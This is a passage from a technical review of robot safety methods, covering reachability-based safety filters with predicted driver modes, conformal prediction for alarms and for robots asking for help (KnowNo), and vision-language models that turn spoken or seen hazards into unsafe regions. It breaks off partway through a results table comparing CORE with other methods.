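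The alarm went off falsely in 4.4% of ordinary cases and detected the abnormal behaviour 91.3% of the time. Conformal prediction controls only the false alarm rate. The calibration data contain no abnormal behaviour, so nothing limits the share of it that the alarm misses, which is the figure that matters for safety. In a test on Trajectron++, a large trajectory predictor, the team flagged a whole trajectory as abnormal if any step exceeded the threshold. The alarm then missed 19 of 230 abnormal trajectories and wrongly flagged 869 of 6,230 ordinary ones, or 13.9%.

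An alarm can also come too late. The corridor robot from the previous section needs 1 m to stop from 2 m/s. If it follows the forecast of a slow walker, it may let the gap shrink to 2.5 m. If the walker then starts running at 3 m/s, the robot would need a gap of 4 m to stop safely. A fallback planner that takes over then would have no safe path.

*CoCoNav* (2026), a system for robots in crowds, checks each plan before the robot moves. If the plan enters a region that the current error bounds rule out, the system tests alternative manoeuvres and finally emergency braking. This catches a bad plan earlier, but the regions still come from pedestrian forecasts and their recent errors. A person who starts to run may be outside those regions before the error bounds grow.

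## Predicted driving intentions inside worst-case reachability

A worst-case bound covers a person who suddenly starts to run, as long as it allows for the fastest physically possible run. In traffic, such bounds quickly fill the whole road. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Volvo's City Safety system, which computes everywhere the car could be in the next half second and checks for objects there. The system works below 35 miles per hour, but at higher speeds the region becomes so large that it would intervene far too often. For a similar reason, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) assumes accelerations of only 2 to 3 m/s² for other vehicles, because limits near 10 m/s² would flag almost every object as a collision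 risk.

*Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applies the worst-case calculation to fewer actions. A trajectory predictor first indicates what the other driver is doing, such as turning left. The guarantee then covers every action that belongs to a left turn, including the most dangerous one.

### Six driving modes

Li and colleagues ran a predictor trained on recordings of real traffic at a T-intersection and an eight-way roundabout. They converted its forecast paths into 4,276 pairs of acceleration and turning rate, and chose a typical action for each of six driving modes. The three straight modes are braking at 1.5 m/s², holding speed and accelerating at 1.5 m/s². The other three are a left turn at 0.2 rad/s, a right turn at 0.25 rad/s and driving round the roundabout at 0.4 rad/s.

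The team computed each pair's distances to the six typical actions, then used k-means clustering to group pairs with similar distances. The action range of a mode is the smallest rectangle that contains all the pairs in its group, and some of these rectangles overlap. Because the pairs come from forecasts, the rectangles cover only predicted actions, and a real driver may brake harder than any forecast in the group.

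The team then solved the reachability equation for each mode, treating the other car as an opponent that may use any action in the rectangle. Each solution gives a safety value function and a backup policy. The team also computed both for "Mode −1", in which the other car may do anything it physically can. Each calculation takes hours because the state has five variables (the other car's relative position and heading, and both speeds), so the team did them in advance and stored the results as lookup tables.

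A car that accelerates sideways at a m/s² moves ½at² metres in t seconds. Over 2 s, it can move up to 6 m to either side if its acceleration is limited to 3 m/s², but only 2 m if the limit is 1 m/s². If 4 m of free road separate the two cars, the robot car has to give way under the first limit but can drive on under the second. The actual unsafe set is smaller than these ranges because the robot car can also take evasive action, but a lower limit shrinks it too.

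### Choosing the mode and the controller

While driving, a classifier looks up the forecast action in the rectangles. An action outside all of them counts as Mode −1. An action inside exactly one belongs to that mode with a probability of 100%. If several rectangles contain it, mode j gets the probability

p_j = (1/d_j) / (sum of 1/d_i over those modes)

where d_i is the distance to the nearest edge of rectangle i. As printed, the formula favours the mode to which the action barely belongs. An action 0.1 inside the edge of "steady speed" and 0.4 inside the edge of "left turn" gets 80% for steady speed.

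The safety filter then compares the chosen mode's value function with a second value function for the kerbs. The task policy drives while both are positive. Otherwise, the backup policy for whichever function is lower takes over.

Li and colleagues calculate the probability of safety as p_predict × p_mode, assuming perfect dynamics and measurements. A forecast probability of 90% and a mode probability of 80% give 72%. But the first factor is the network's own estimate and the second is a ratio of distances, and no proof connects either to how often drivers do what the system expects. *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2023) replaces the modes with intervals around the forecast actions, and widens or narrows the intervals according to how often drivers leave them. This gives the intervals a statistical basis, although such updates control the long-run average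 rate at which drivers leave them.

### The T-intersection and the roundabout

The team simulated three pairs of paths at each site, with 10 or 20 starting positions per pair and a target speed of 2 m/s for the robot car. Without a filter, the cars came within 1 m of each other 55 times in total. The count fell to 4 with the mode-based filter and to 2 with a filter that always assumed the full physical range. Li and colleagues describe these counts as trials in one passage and as time steps in another, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

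The benefit of prediction should show in how far the filter pushes the car off its planned path:

| Case | Average deviation, mode-based | Average deviation, full range | Largest deviation, mode-based | Largest deviation, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-intersection 1 | 3.39 m | 2.01 m | 16.70 m | 4.02 m |
| T-intersection 2 | 1.78 m | 2.10 m | 3.32 m | 5.81 m |
| T-intersection 3 | 1.45 m | 1.82 m | 2.98 m | 3.53 m |
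| Roundabout 1 | 2.32 m | 2.81 m | 3.96 m | 4.60 m |
| Roundabout 2 | 2.95 m | 4.70 m | 7.17 m | 16.62 m |
| Roundabout 3 | 1.90 m | 2.36 m | 4.33 m | 5.05 m |

In five of the six cases, the mode-based filter reduced the average deviation by 15% to 37%. In the first case at the T-intersection, it steered the car towards the kerb to avoid oncoming traffic. The kerb controller then took over and forced the car further along, until it could no longer return to its path. Li and colleagues say the car needs a better high-level planner. The filter also computes the two value functions separately, so it can miss situations where the car is able to avoid either the other car or the kerb, but not both.

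### When the mode is wrong

The simulated human driver followed the forecast exactly, so these experiments never tested a wrongly predicted mode. Suppose the robot car relies on the 1 m/s² bound with 4 m of free road, and the other car pulls over at 3 m/s², crossing the 4 m in 1.6 s. If the classifier switches to Mode −1 after half a second, 1.1 s remain, but the robot car needs 2 s to stop from 10 m/s if it brakes at 5 m/s². The robot car may therefore already be in the unsafe set of Mode −1 when the classifier switches.

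This can happen even if the classifier never makes a mistake. A driver who finishes a left turn and accelerates has changed modes, and the method does not ensure that a state outside the first mode's unsafe set is also outside the second's. The guarantee for a mode therefore holds only while the driver stays in that mode.

*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) tests what happens when the forecast is wrong. It uses Trajectron++ to predict another car's actions in two situations that are rare in the predictor's training data. In the first, a stationary car starts a U-turn from the rightmost lane as the robot car approaches at 21 m/s. Trajectron++ predicted that the other car would stay put or move slowly, so the robot car detected the danger only 10.49 m before the stop line. It crashed because it needs 22 m to stop, even when braking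 at 10 m/s². In the second, the other driver ran a stop sign, and the robot car also crashed.

The remedy compares each observed action with the forecast. If the forecast rated the action unlikely, the system lowers its confidence estimate for the predictor and widens the range of actions in the reachability calculation. With this change, the robot car in the U-turn case detected the danger 52.46 m before the line and stopped with moderate braking. It also stopped in time at the stop sign.

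However, Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest confidence level by hand on these same two scenarios. They also chose a narrow range, which covers only the central 7.5% of the forecast probability for each control at full confidence and about 41% of the original forecast at the lowest confidence. Their method reacts sooner to surprises, but it doesn't bound how often drivers leave the range.

### Learning the range from the driver

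Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, learn each driver's range of actions from that driver's behaviour instead of using modes. The range starts deliberately small, at ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it, and grows whenever the driver does something outside it. The planner computes two trajectories that share their first 0.4 s. One is planned for the expected course of events, and the other avoids everywhere the driver could go with actions in the learned range.

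They tested this in a highway simulation based on recorded traffic, in which a car changes lanes, pauses and then cuts in abruptly. Each planner had 33 runs:

| Range assumed for the other cars | Runs with a collision | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|
| None, other cars keep their velocity | 27.27% | 19.86 m/s |
| Worst case, ±3 m/s² | 0% | 15.75 m/s |
| Learned while driving | 0% | 19.31 m/s |

Using the worst-case range reduced speed by 21%, compared with 3% for the learned range. There were no collisions in 33 runs, but the true collision rate could be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence.

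The safety theorems assume that the driver stays within the learned range. A sudden swerve by a driver who has been steady so far violates this assumption when the guarantee matters most. With the initial range, the planner allows for only 0.2 m of sideways movement from acceleration over 2 s, and it allows for more only after the driver has made an unexpected move. For continuous driving, the theorems also require more than one planning horizon, here 4 s, between updates.

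### Keeping the worst case as a last check

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a worst-case unsafe set and tries to recover freedom of movement through better planning. Its diffusion planner starts from random control sequences and refines them step by step into a good trajectory. During refinement, the safety value function penalises trajectories that pass through the unsafe set. Afterwards, the same function serves as a control barrier function in a filter that accounts for the most dangerous action of each other car.

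The test was a U-turn across the path of two other cars, simulated at quarter scale. Each of these cars randomly yielded, ignored the robot car or accelerated to block it, while the planner always assumed they would keep a constant velocity. Over 100 trials, DualShield completed every U-turn without a collision, in 4.7 s on average. The same kind of planner with only a distance penalty was slightly faster, at 4.3 s, but collided in 10% of trials. An earlier method, DualGuard-MPPI, used the same value function with a different planner. It also had no collisions, but completed only 80% of the U-turns and took 7.39 s. This suggests that a robot can move much more freely by planning around the unsafe set early, without making the set smaller.

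The set is narrower than "worst case" suggests, though. It limits the other cars' turning to 10 degrees per second, less than the 11.5 of a typical left turn in Li's modes. It also covers only the next second. At the simulated acceleration limit of 1 m/s², a car moving at 2 m/s needs two seconds to stop, so the value function can be positive when a later collision is already unavoidable. A slack variable lets the filter violate its condition at a high penalty. Each planning step took 0.78 s on average, although the controller is meant to act every 0.1 s.

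### A cyclist's reactions and a safety reward

Overtaking a cyclist is a common case in which worst-case bounds leave a car stuck. Noronha and Oh (2026) address it in *Interacting safely with cyclists using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and reinforcement learning*, a manuscript completed in 2020. They first use an ordinary safety value function to label states as safe or dangerous. They then train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on the safe states, and it reconstructs dangerous ones poorly. They treat the trained autoencoder as a model of how the cyclist responds to the car and use it to restrict the cyclist's actions in a new reachability calculation.

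The new unsafe set is larger in one region, where the car is about 2 m from the cyclist but much slower. In the paper's interpretation, a cyclist would find these situations threatening. However, the model learned from labels and synthetic states, not from cyclists' reports of how they felt.

The new value function is then part of the reward for a deep Q-network, which learns by trial and error which action yields the most reward. No filter overrides the network, so it may enter the unsafe set when the time saved outweighs the penalty. On 60 test trajectories, 31.6% of the states it encountered were in the unsafe set, compared with 39.0% for human drivers and 36.8% for an earlier method. It took 233 s in total, compared with 253 s for the human drivers and 199 s for the earlier method. None of the three came within 1 m of a cyclist. The 39.0% for human drivers shows how much ordinary driving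 a worst-case set forbids. But a policy with almost a third of its states in the unsafe set relies on cyclists avoiding worst-case behavior, so this design allows more freedom of movement but no longer guarantees safety.

### Switching to another manoeuvre

A filter can also restrict movement by keeping to a plan that no longer works. If the task policy plans to park on the right and a wall blocks the way, an ordinary filter may keep the car safe by stopping it at the wall permanently. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) lets the filter consider all the manoeuvres that the task policy proposes. These modes are the robot's own options, not another driver's intentions.

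The policy supplies several candidate trajectories μ_m with weights α_m and covariances Σ_m, which describe how far the car may stray from each. At every step, the filter solves

minimise −log Σ_m α_m N(x; μ_m, Σ_m) over trajectories x that satisfy the constraints

The first Σ_m is a sum over the manoeuvres, and N is the normal density centred on a candidate. A trajectory scores well if it is close to any candidate with substantial weight, so if the manoeuvre with the highest weight is blocked, the method can choose another without an explicit switching rule.

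In 50 parking scenarios with a wall in front of the preferred spaces, this filter reached a space every time when it planned 2 s ahead. A filter that followed only the preferred manoeuvre never reached one, nor did a filter that corrected each manoeuvre separately and then chose the best. In 50 scenarios without the wall, the new filter succeeded 49 times, the single-manoeuvre filter 50 times and the separate-correction filter 17 times. None of the filters caused a collision.

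The drawback is that the method does not guarantee safety beyond the planning horizon. Jun and Joa state that a safe trajectory at one step does not ensure that another exists at the next, and they used only stationary obstacles. Their simulated car can also stop from 3 m/s within a single 0.1 s step, which makes stopping a far more dependable fallback than it would be for a real car.

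## Language models that take a person's rule or ask for help

Trajectory predictors predict how people move, but an engineer still has to write down what counts as a failure. In a home or a warehouse, this can change within minutes. If someone spills coffee or closes an aisle with caution tape, the robot's map of walls and furniture won't show it, but people nearby can tell the robot in a sentence. Some researchers use a language model to turn that sentence into a new part of the failure set. Others don't change the failure set and instead have the robot ask a person when an instruction is unclear.

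### From a sentence to an unsafe set

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a safety filter that accepts new rules while the robot is driving. The robot starts with a failure set taken from its map. When a person says "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape", the system does the following:

1. OWLv2, a vision-language model that finds objects from a description, receives the camera image and all commands so far, and draws a box around whatever matches.
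2. The camera's depth measurements project the box onto the floor.
3. The system adds this patch of floor to the failure set.
4. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability recomputes the safety value function and the backup policy.

The third step only ever adds area. If OWLv2 draws a box around the wrong thing, that patch of floor stays forbidden.

The fourth step has to finish while the robot is moving. The robot's state has only three variables (two for position and one for heading), which keeps the calculation small. The team also uses warm starting, which speeds up the calculation by starting from the previous value function. Tape across one aisle does not affect the value of states at the other end of the building, so only the values near the tape have to change. In one simulation, the update took 3 s. Until the update finishes, the filter treats the taped area as free floor, and the simulated robot,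 with a top speed of 1 m/s, can travel up to 3 m.

Santos's team tested the effect of this delay in a simulated living room with an exercise corner, giving the command after 6, 9 or 12 seconds. When the command came at 9 seconds, a planner that knew about the forbidden area but had no safety filter could no longer turn away in time, but the filter still kept the robot out. At 12 seconds, the command came too late for the filter as well, and the backup policy could only steer the robot out of the area as fast as possible.

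The team also compared four controllers in this room and in a hallway with an expensive rug. The two that knew only the map drove through the forbidden areas. The planner that received the language rule but had no filter collided in the living room and drove over the rug in the hallway. Only the controller with both the rule and the filter obeyed all the constraints. In a test with a real robot and caution tape, it took 26.2 s to reach the goal, while the planner that cut through the taped area took 17.6 s. The team reports a single yes or no for each controller and scene, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it fails.

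The reachability guarantee applies to the failure set that OWLv2 produced, but the set that should count is what the paper calls "the failure set in the human's mind". How well the two match depends on the wording of the command. The detected area was 0.83 times the true size when the command named the "floormat and weights", but 4.04 times the true size, covering most of the room, when it named the "exercise station". An area of the right size could still be in the wrong place. The overlap between detected and true areas was fairly low throughout, which the team attributes to ignoring distant pixels.

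### Rules about speed, distance and "under"

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) uses GPT-4o to translate each instruction into a short form with fixed fields: the type of rule, the object, a distance to keep, and limits on driving and turning speed. "Stay 0.25 m away from cars" becomes an exclusion rule with the object "car" and a distance of 0.25 m. The speed limits allow rules such as "move slowly near the bed", which a box on the floor cannot express. A person can check this form before the robot acts on it, which is harder with a box that changes with every camera image.

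Two image models then outline the object. The first recognises objects from free-form descriptions but draws rough borders, while the second draws accurate borders around objects but does not label them. The system keeps the second model's outlines that overlap enough with the region the first model identified, and builds a map from them.

GPT-4o translated the instructions correctly in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In the driving simulations, Feng's team compared its object outlines with the boxes from Santos's method, using the same safety filter for both. On four instructions such as "avoid the swimming pool", with five runs each, the robot using boxes broke the rule in 30% of runs and ran out of time in 45% because the boxes blocked its way. With the outlines, it never broke the rule and ran out of time for this reason in 5% of runs. With only 20 runs,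 the true violation rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The simulation also assumed perfect sensors. The robot obeyed speed rules in 93% of runs.

The more flexible rules come with a weaker guarantee. At each step, Feng's filter samples 50 control sequences, refines them in two rounds, and looks for one that stays safe over a short horizon, rather than computing an unsafe set. Feng and colleagues state that this does not formally ensure a safe action will exist at the next step, but they consider it sufficient in practice because a slow robot can stop within a few steps.

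### A cup of water above a laptop

Whether a robot arm's movement is safe can depend on what the arm is holding. The arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a cup of water. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, ask GPT-4o about the held object and each object in the scene. For a cup of water near a laptop, it returns the pair (laptop, above) as a forbidden position, "caution" near the laptop, and "constrained rotation" for the gripper.

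Control barrier functions enforce the first two. The system fits a smooth shape around the laptop and extends it upward beyond the arm's reach. A function g equals 1 on the surface of this shape and is larger outside, so h = g − 1 is non-negative wherever the gripper may go. When caution is required, the system lowers the limit on how fast h may fall. In one demonstration, the ordinary limit was h² per second and the cautious limit was a quarter of that.

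Suppose the forbidden region extends 0.2 m from its centre and the gripper, approaching from the side, is 0.3 m from that centre. For the simplest shape, g is (0.3/0.2)² = 2.25, so h is 1.25 and may fall by at most 1.56 per second. The gripper can therefore approach at up to about 10 cm/s, or 2.6 cm/s with caution.

The rotation rule is weaker because Brunke's team turned it into a penalty to ensure that the optimisation has a solution. The filter may therefore tilt the cup when it cannot satisfy the other constraints without doing so. The penalty reduced the gripper's median rotation speed by 75%, but the guarantee does not cover a spill caused by tilting.

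The team drove the arm by remote control along 40 trajectories per method. With a cup of water near a laptop and books, the arm violated a constraint 59% of the time without a filter and 42% of the time with a filter that only prevents collisions. With the full filter, the arm violated no constraints in any scene. This count covers only the constraints GPT-4o generated, so a hazard missing from its list could not be counted as a violation.

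A separate benchmark of more than 50 constraints tested how accurately GPT-4o lists them. When asked for all constraints in one prompt, it found 78% of the true ones, and only 29% of those it listed were correct. With a separate prompt for each pair of objects, it found 99%, and 60% of those it listed were correct. For safety, finding nearly all hazards matters more than avoiding unnecessary rules, though unnecessary rules restrict the arm. The 99% may be optimistic for new scenes, because the team adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on its validation data.

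### KnowNo: asking when more than one option remains

A person's instruction may also be ambiguous. "Place the bowl in the microwave" could refer to either bowl if a plastic one and a metal one are on the counter. In 2023, planners built on language models tended to pick one confidently. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when the robot should ask for help.

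The language model writes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which action is right, and the probability it assigns to each option's letter is that option's score. Scoring letters avoids comparing the probabilities of whole sentences, which depend heavily on sentence length.

The scores alone are unreliable, so the team collects scenarios in which a person has marked the correct option. The error in each scenario is 1 minus the score of that option. With 99 scenarios and a target of 85%, the team uses the 85th smallest error, because (99 + 1) × 0.85 = 85. If that error is 0.80, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 0.20. The table leaves out the fifth option.

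| Option | Score for "the bowl" | Score for "the plastic bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| A: put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| B: put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| C: put the plastic bowl in the sink | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| D: put the apple in the microwave | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If the person says "the bowl", A and B remain, so the robot asks which one they mean. If they say "the plastic bowl", only A remains and the robot acts. A poor language model gives low scores to correct options, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased towards the letters D and E regardless of which options they labelled. KnowNo still reached its target with GPT-3.5, but the robot asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with Google's PaLM 2.

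For tasks with several steps, Ren's team sets one threshold for the whole task, using the lowest score of a correct option at any step. The risk doesn't have to be divided among the steps, as it is in Lindemann's pedestrian planner. This also avoids the circular dependence seen at the pedestrian crossing. If each step has one correct option, the robot either takes it, with or without help, or fails the task, so the threshold doesn't change which situations a successful robot meets.

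### What KnowNo guarantees

The team's settings guarantee that the set contains the intended option in at least 85% of new scenarios from the same distribution. This holds with 99% confidence for the robot's one calibration set. By the team's formula, achieving this with 400 examples requires calibrating for about 89% coverage.

To turn this into a guarantee that the robot completes 85% of its tasks, the team assumes that the text given to the planner describes the objects correctly, that the person answers faithfully, and that the arm can carry out every plan. The last assumption failed in an office kitchen, where the plan was right in 87% of trials but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. Without help, the figures were 62% and 51%. A simpler method, which adds options in order of score until their scores sum to a fixed level, matched KnowNo's planning success but asked for help in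 81% of trials, compared with KnowNo's 67%.

The guarantee does not cover physical safety. If a person wants the metal bowl put in the microwave, the guarantee counts doing so as a success, even though it is dangerous. During calibration, the team can mark only the safe options as correct, and its data did include such cases. A dangerous choice then counts as an error, but so does fetching the wrong drink, and the permitted 15% error rate covers both. Because that rate is an average over situations, the robot could get every hazardous instruction wrong and still meet the target if such instructions are rare.

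### Later versions of KnowNo

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024) point out in *Introspective Planning* that KnowNo can also succeed while asking a useless question. If someone wants a soda and the set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the intended drink is in the set, but the apple shows that the planner has not understood the request. Their planner retrieves worked examples of reasoning about similar instructions before scoring the options, which leads to smaller sets. They also measure how often a set contains an unsafe option and how often the robot carries out an unsafe action without asking. KnowNo's success rate does not capture these dangerous choices, but the conformal guarantee still covers only whether the set contains the intended option.

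*CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce the number of questions by retraining the language model so that its sets more often contain a single option. It then applies conformal prediction as before.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever the planner chooses. The robot's policy proposes ten sequences of movements, a world model predicts what the camera would see after each, and a vision-language model describes the results in words. The options are therefore things the robot is likely to do, plus "none of the above". If only one sequence remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its movements by remote control.

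The theorem guarantees that, at any decision, the set contains all the correct options with the chosen probability, provided the descriptions match what the movements would actually do. This condition replaces an assumption about the arm with one about the world model and the descriptions. On a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its policy disagreed.

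*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) goes further by calibrating on complete task runs. It sets the level of uncertainty at which a vision-language-action model calls an expert, and it measures success over the whole task, so an arm that drops the cup counts as a failure even if the plan was right. A survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), notes that SayCan, a planner older than KnowNo, combined the language model's score with an estimate of whether the action would succeed in the current situation. KnowNo added a statistical guarantee, which SayCan lacked, but scored only the text.

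### If the person forgets a hazard

If someone tells the robot to avoid the caution tape but forgets to mention the coffee spill beside it, Santos's filter treats the spill as free floor. The value function is positive there, so the robot drives through, and the mathematical guarantee still holds because the spill was never in the failure set. The experiments tested this kind of omission with a controller that had a filter but no language rule. In the living room, the robot drove through the exercise area, and the filter was active 0% of the time. Feng's team found the same problem with a filter given only the map, which kept the robot out of the forbidden zones in 25% of runs.

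Forgetting affects KnowNo differently, because the robot asks for help only when it finds an instruction ambiguous, even if the instruction is dangerous. If someone says "place the metal bowl in the microwave", probably only one option remains, and the robot carries it out without asking. Liang and colleagues include this instruction in their safety tests. Even when the robot does ask, a person who isn't thinking about metal in microwaves may choose the wrong bowl, and KnowNo treats the answer as correct.

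Brunke's method relies less on the person's memory because GPT-4o lists the hazards. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues argue that user-given rules require someone who knows the surroundings, so they have a vision-language model infer the rules from what the robot sees.

### If the model finds the wrong object

Even if the person names every hazard, the model may mark the wrong place. An area that is too large delays the robot or blocks its route, as it did in 45% of the runs with boxes. An area that is too small or in the wrong place fails to keep the robot away from the hazard. Feng and colleagues list missed objects and drift in the robot's position estimate among the ways their system can fail. With KnowNo, if the object detector labels the metal bowl as plastic, the robot will heat metal even if the planner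 chooses the intended option.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter that takes the rule as text, so it can follow a new rule without recomputing anything. When a simulated arm had to place a block without touching the named objects, the filter reduced collisions from 76% to 46% of runs, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In another test, the rule named a cube of a certain colour, but the scene contained only cylinders, one of them in that colour. The filter guided the arm to that cylinder in 64% of runs. Tabbara and colleagues note that whether it should have refused depends on what the person meant.

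They also asked eleven vision-language models whether a camera image showed that a named object had been disturbed. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the failures and 95.2% of the safe images. GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8% of the failures. A safety filter can tolerate false alarms more easily than missed failures, so the team trained its filter with exact distances from the simulator instead.

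In the 2025 version of their paper, Santos and colleagues call calibrating the vision-language model's output crucial. Conformal prediction could in principle do this, if a team measured how far true hazards extend beyond the detected areas and enlarged new areas accordingly. This works when the detected areas are slightly too small. But when the model misses a hazard completely, no finite enlargement is enough, so that scene counts as an infinite error. If this happens in five of 99 calibration scenes and the permitted risk is 5%, the required enlargement is infinite, and the robot would have to treat the whole floor as forbidden.

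## A vision-language model that writes the safety rules on the spot

With CORE, a system built by Ravichandran and colleagues, a robot starts without a map or a list of hazards, and nobody has to point hazards out to it. Every few seconds, CORE gives a vision-language model the camera image and prompts it to identify the areas that are unsafe in the current situation. A control barrier function then keeps the robot out of those areas, and a theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that it enters an unsafe area the model has missed.

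### From a wet floor sign to a corrected motion

A robot drives down a hospital corridor where a cleaner has put up a wet floor sign. A filter that only avoids obstacles would steer around the sign and across the wet floor. CORE does the following:

1. The VLM, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, receives the image and a prompt. The prompt describes types of hazard in general terms, such as objects that make the area around them dangerous, without mentioning wet floor signs. The model writes a short justification and then the rule AROUND(wet_floor_sign).
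2. SAM3, a network that outlines objects from a description, marks the pixels that show the sign. The AROUND rule widens this patch by about 25 pixels on each side.
3. The camera's depth measurements turn pixels into positions. In the simulated camera, a pixel 55 columns to the right of the image centre and 5 m away lies 1 m to the robot's right.
4. These positions fill cells in a grid map of the floor, each 20 cm wide. The barrier function h is the signed distance from the robot to the nearest unsafe region, which is positive outside the region and negative inside.
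5. The usual quadratic program corrects the task policy's velocity, letting h fall by at most 0.25h per second.

Ravichandran and colleagues assume a top speed of 0.35 m/s in their safety calculation. At that speed, the last step starts to slow the robot 1.4 m from the region. When the robot is 0.4 m away, it may approach at no more than 0.1 m/s.

The VLM can use three other rules. NEAR puts a collision buffer around a solid object, ON marks a surface meant for driving, and BETWEEN closes the gaps between objects such as traffic cones. To apply BETWEEN, the model has to distinguish a line of cones that blocks a path from a few scattered cones that don't.

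Because the AROUND buffer is measured in pixels, the width of the forbidden strip beside the sign depends on how far away the robot was when it saw the sign, even though the wet patch stays the same size. With the simulated camera, 25 pixels correspond to about 0.6 m at a distance of 7 m but only 0.3 m at 3 m.

### The trajectory theorem

The barrier function deals with regions on the map, so the theorem is about regions that the VLM has not noticed yet. Let r be the distance to the nearest of these. The proof follows the quantity

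D = c/(r + ℓ)

where c and ℓ are positive constants. D grows as the robot approaches an unnoticed region and reaches its maximum of c/ℓ when the robot enters it. With the values used for CORE's certificate, c = 1 and ℓ = 0.1, D is 0.24 at a distance of 4 m, 1 at 0.9 m and 10 at the edge of the region.

Driving can increase D, but looking reduces its expected value, because a nearby hazard is unlikely to go unnoticed in several images. The proof combines this with Ville's inequality: if a non-negative quantity is never expected to rise, given everything that has happened so far, the probability that it ever reaches ten times its starting value is at most 10%. So if the maximum is 10 and the robot holds the expected value of D at 1, the probability that it enters an unnoticed region at any point in the run is at most 10%.

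The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- **Safe initialisation:** when the robot starts, there is no unnoticed unsafe region within a radius R, which is 4 m in the experiments.
- **A known detection function:** for each distance r, the team has a lower bound m(r) on the probability that a single look reveals a hazard there. This bound may be wrong in a share γ of contexts.
- **Enough looks:** the robot looks often enough, or drives slowly enough, to keep the expected value of D below (δ − γ)c/ℓ.

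The probability of ever entering an unsafe region is then at most δ. Here γ is the share of contexts in which looking again does not help, for example because the VLM cannot read a sign in an unfamiliar script. If δ is 10% and γ is 3%, the remaining contexts may contribute a risk of up to 7%.

### Correlated errors

On test images, CORE's VLM identified 85% of the unsafe regions. How safe this makes the robot depends on whether the misses are independent. If each look has a separate 15% chance of missing the sign, three looks all miss it with a probability of 0.15³, or 0.3%. If the model always misses the same signs, three looks miss 15%, the same as one look. A test that shows each scene once cannot distinguish these cases:

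| Pattern behind an 85% detection rate | Hazards missed after three looks |
|---|---|
| Every hazard has a 15% chance of being missed at each look | 0.3% |
| The VLM always misses 10% of hazards and detects the rest 94.4% of the time | 10% |
| The VLM always misses 15% of hazards and never misses the rest | 15% |

Misses are likely to be correlated, because the same model receives the same prompt and a nearly identical image a few seconds later. Whatever hid the sign in the first image probably hides it in the second. However, the experiments show that the correlation is not total. In one hospital trial, the VLM listed a trash can and a table as obstacles and the floor as safe, but missed a wet floor sign visible in the image. It detected the sign in the other four trials of that task, which began from different positions.

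Ravichandran and colleagues nevertheless assumed that successive looks were independent when they computed their certificate. They lowered the detection rate from 85% to 75% to allow for the small number of test images. A robot travelling at 0.35 m/s takes 11.4 s to cover 4 m, which leaves time for three looks if each takes about 3 s. Three independent looks, each with a 75% chance of detecting a hazard, would miss 1.6% of hazards. After allowing for hazards noticed late, the team certified that 90% of trajectories are safe.

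The team describes setting aside a third of the permitted risk for γ but sets γ to zero in the detailed calculation, a choice it acknowledges is not conservative. If the VLM failed in the same quarter of contexts every time, the certificate would cover only 75% of trajectories.

The robot may also get fewer than three looks. The VLM took 4.1 s per image in the team's tests, so it returns only two answers in 11.4 s, and two independent looks miss 6% of hazards. CORE discards measurements closer than 3 m, where nearby objects block the camera's view, and beyond 7 m, where depth becomes unreliable. A robot that sees the sign from 7 m away therefore has 4 m in which to detect it. If the sign first comes into view around a corner at 4 m, the robot has only 1 m. If it first appears at 2.5 m, CORE never adds it to the map.

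The risk also grows with the number of hazards. Suppose the task policy heads straight for one hazard after another and the VLM misses each with an independent probability of 1.6%. After seven hazards, the chance of having entered at least one is above 10%. Ville's inequality doesn't prevent this, because it requires that the expected value of D not rise, and each new hazard raises it. A certificate calculated for one approach to a hazard is therefore of little use for judging the risk over a day's work in a busy hospital.

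### Simulated trials and a real robot

The team simulated a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. Each had two tasks in which the task policy steered the robot towards a violation, such as driving through a line of cones, and two harmless tasks, such as passing through a narrow aisle. With five repetitions per task, this gave 60 trials for each method:

| Method | Harmless tasks completed | Violations prevented | Overall success |
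|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% | 95% |
| Rules from a language model before the start | 93.3% | 16.6% | 55% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 100% | 0% | 50% |

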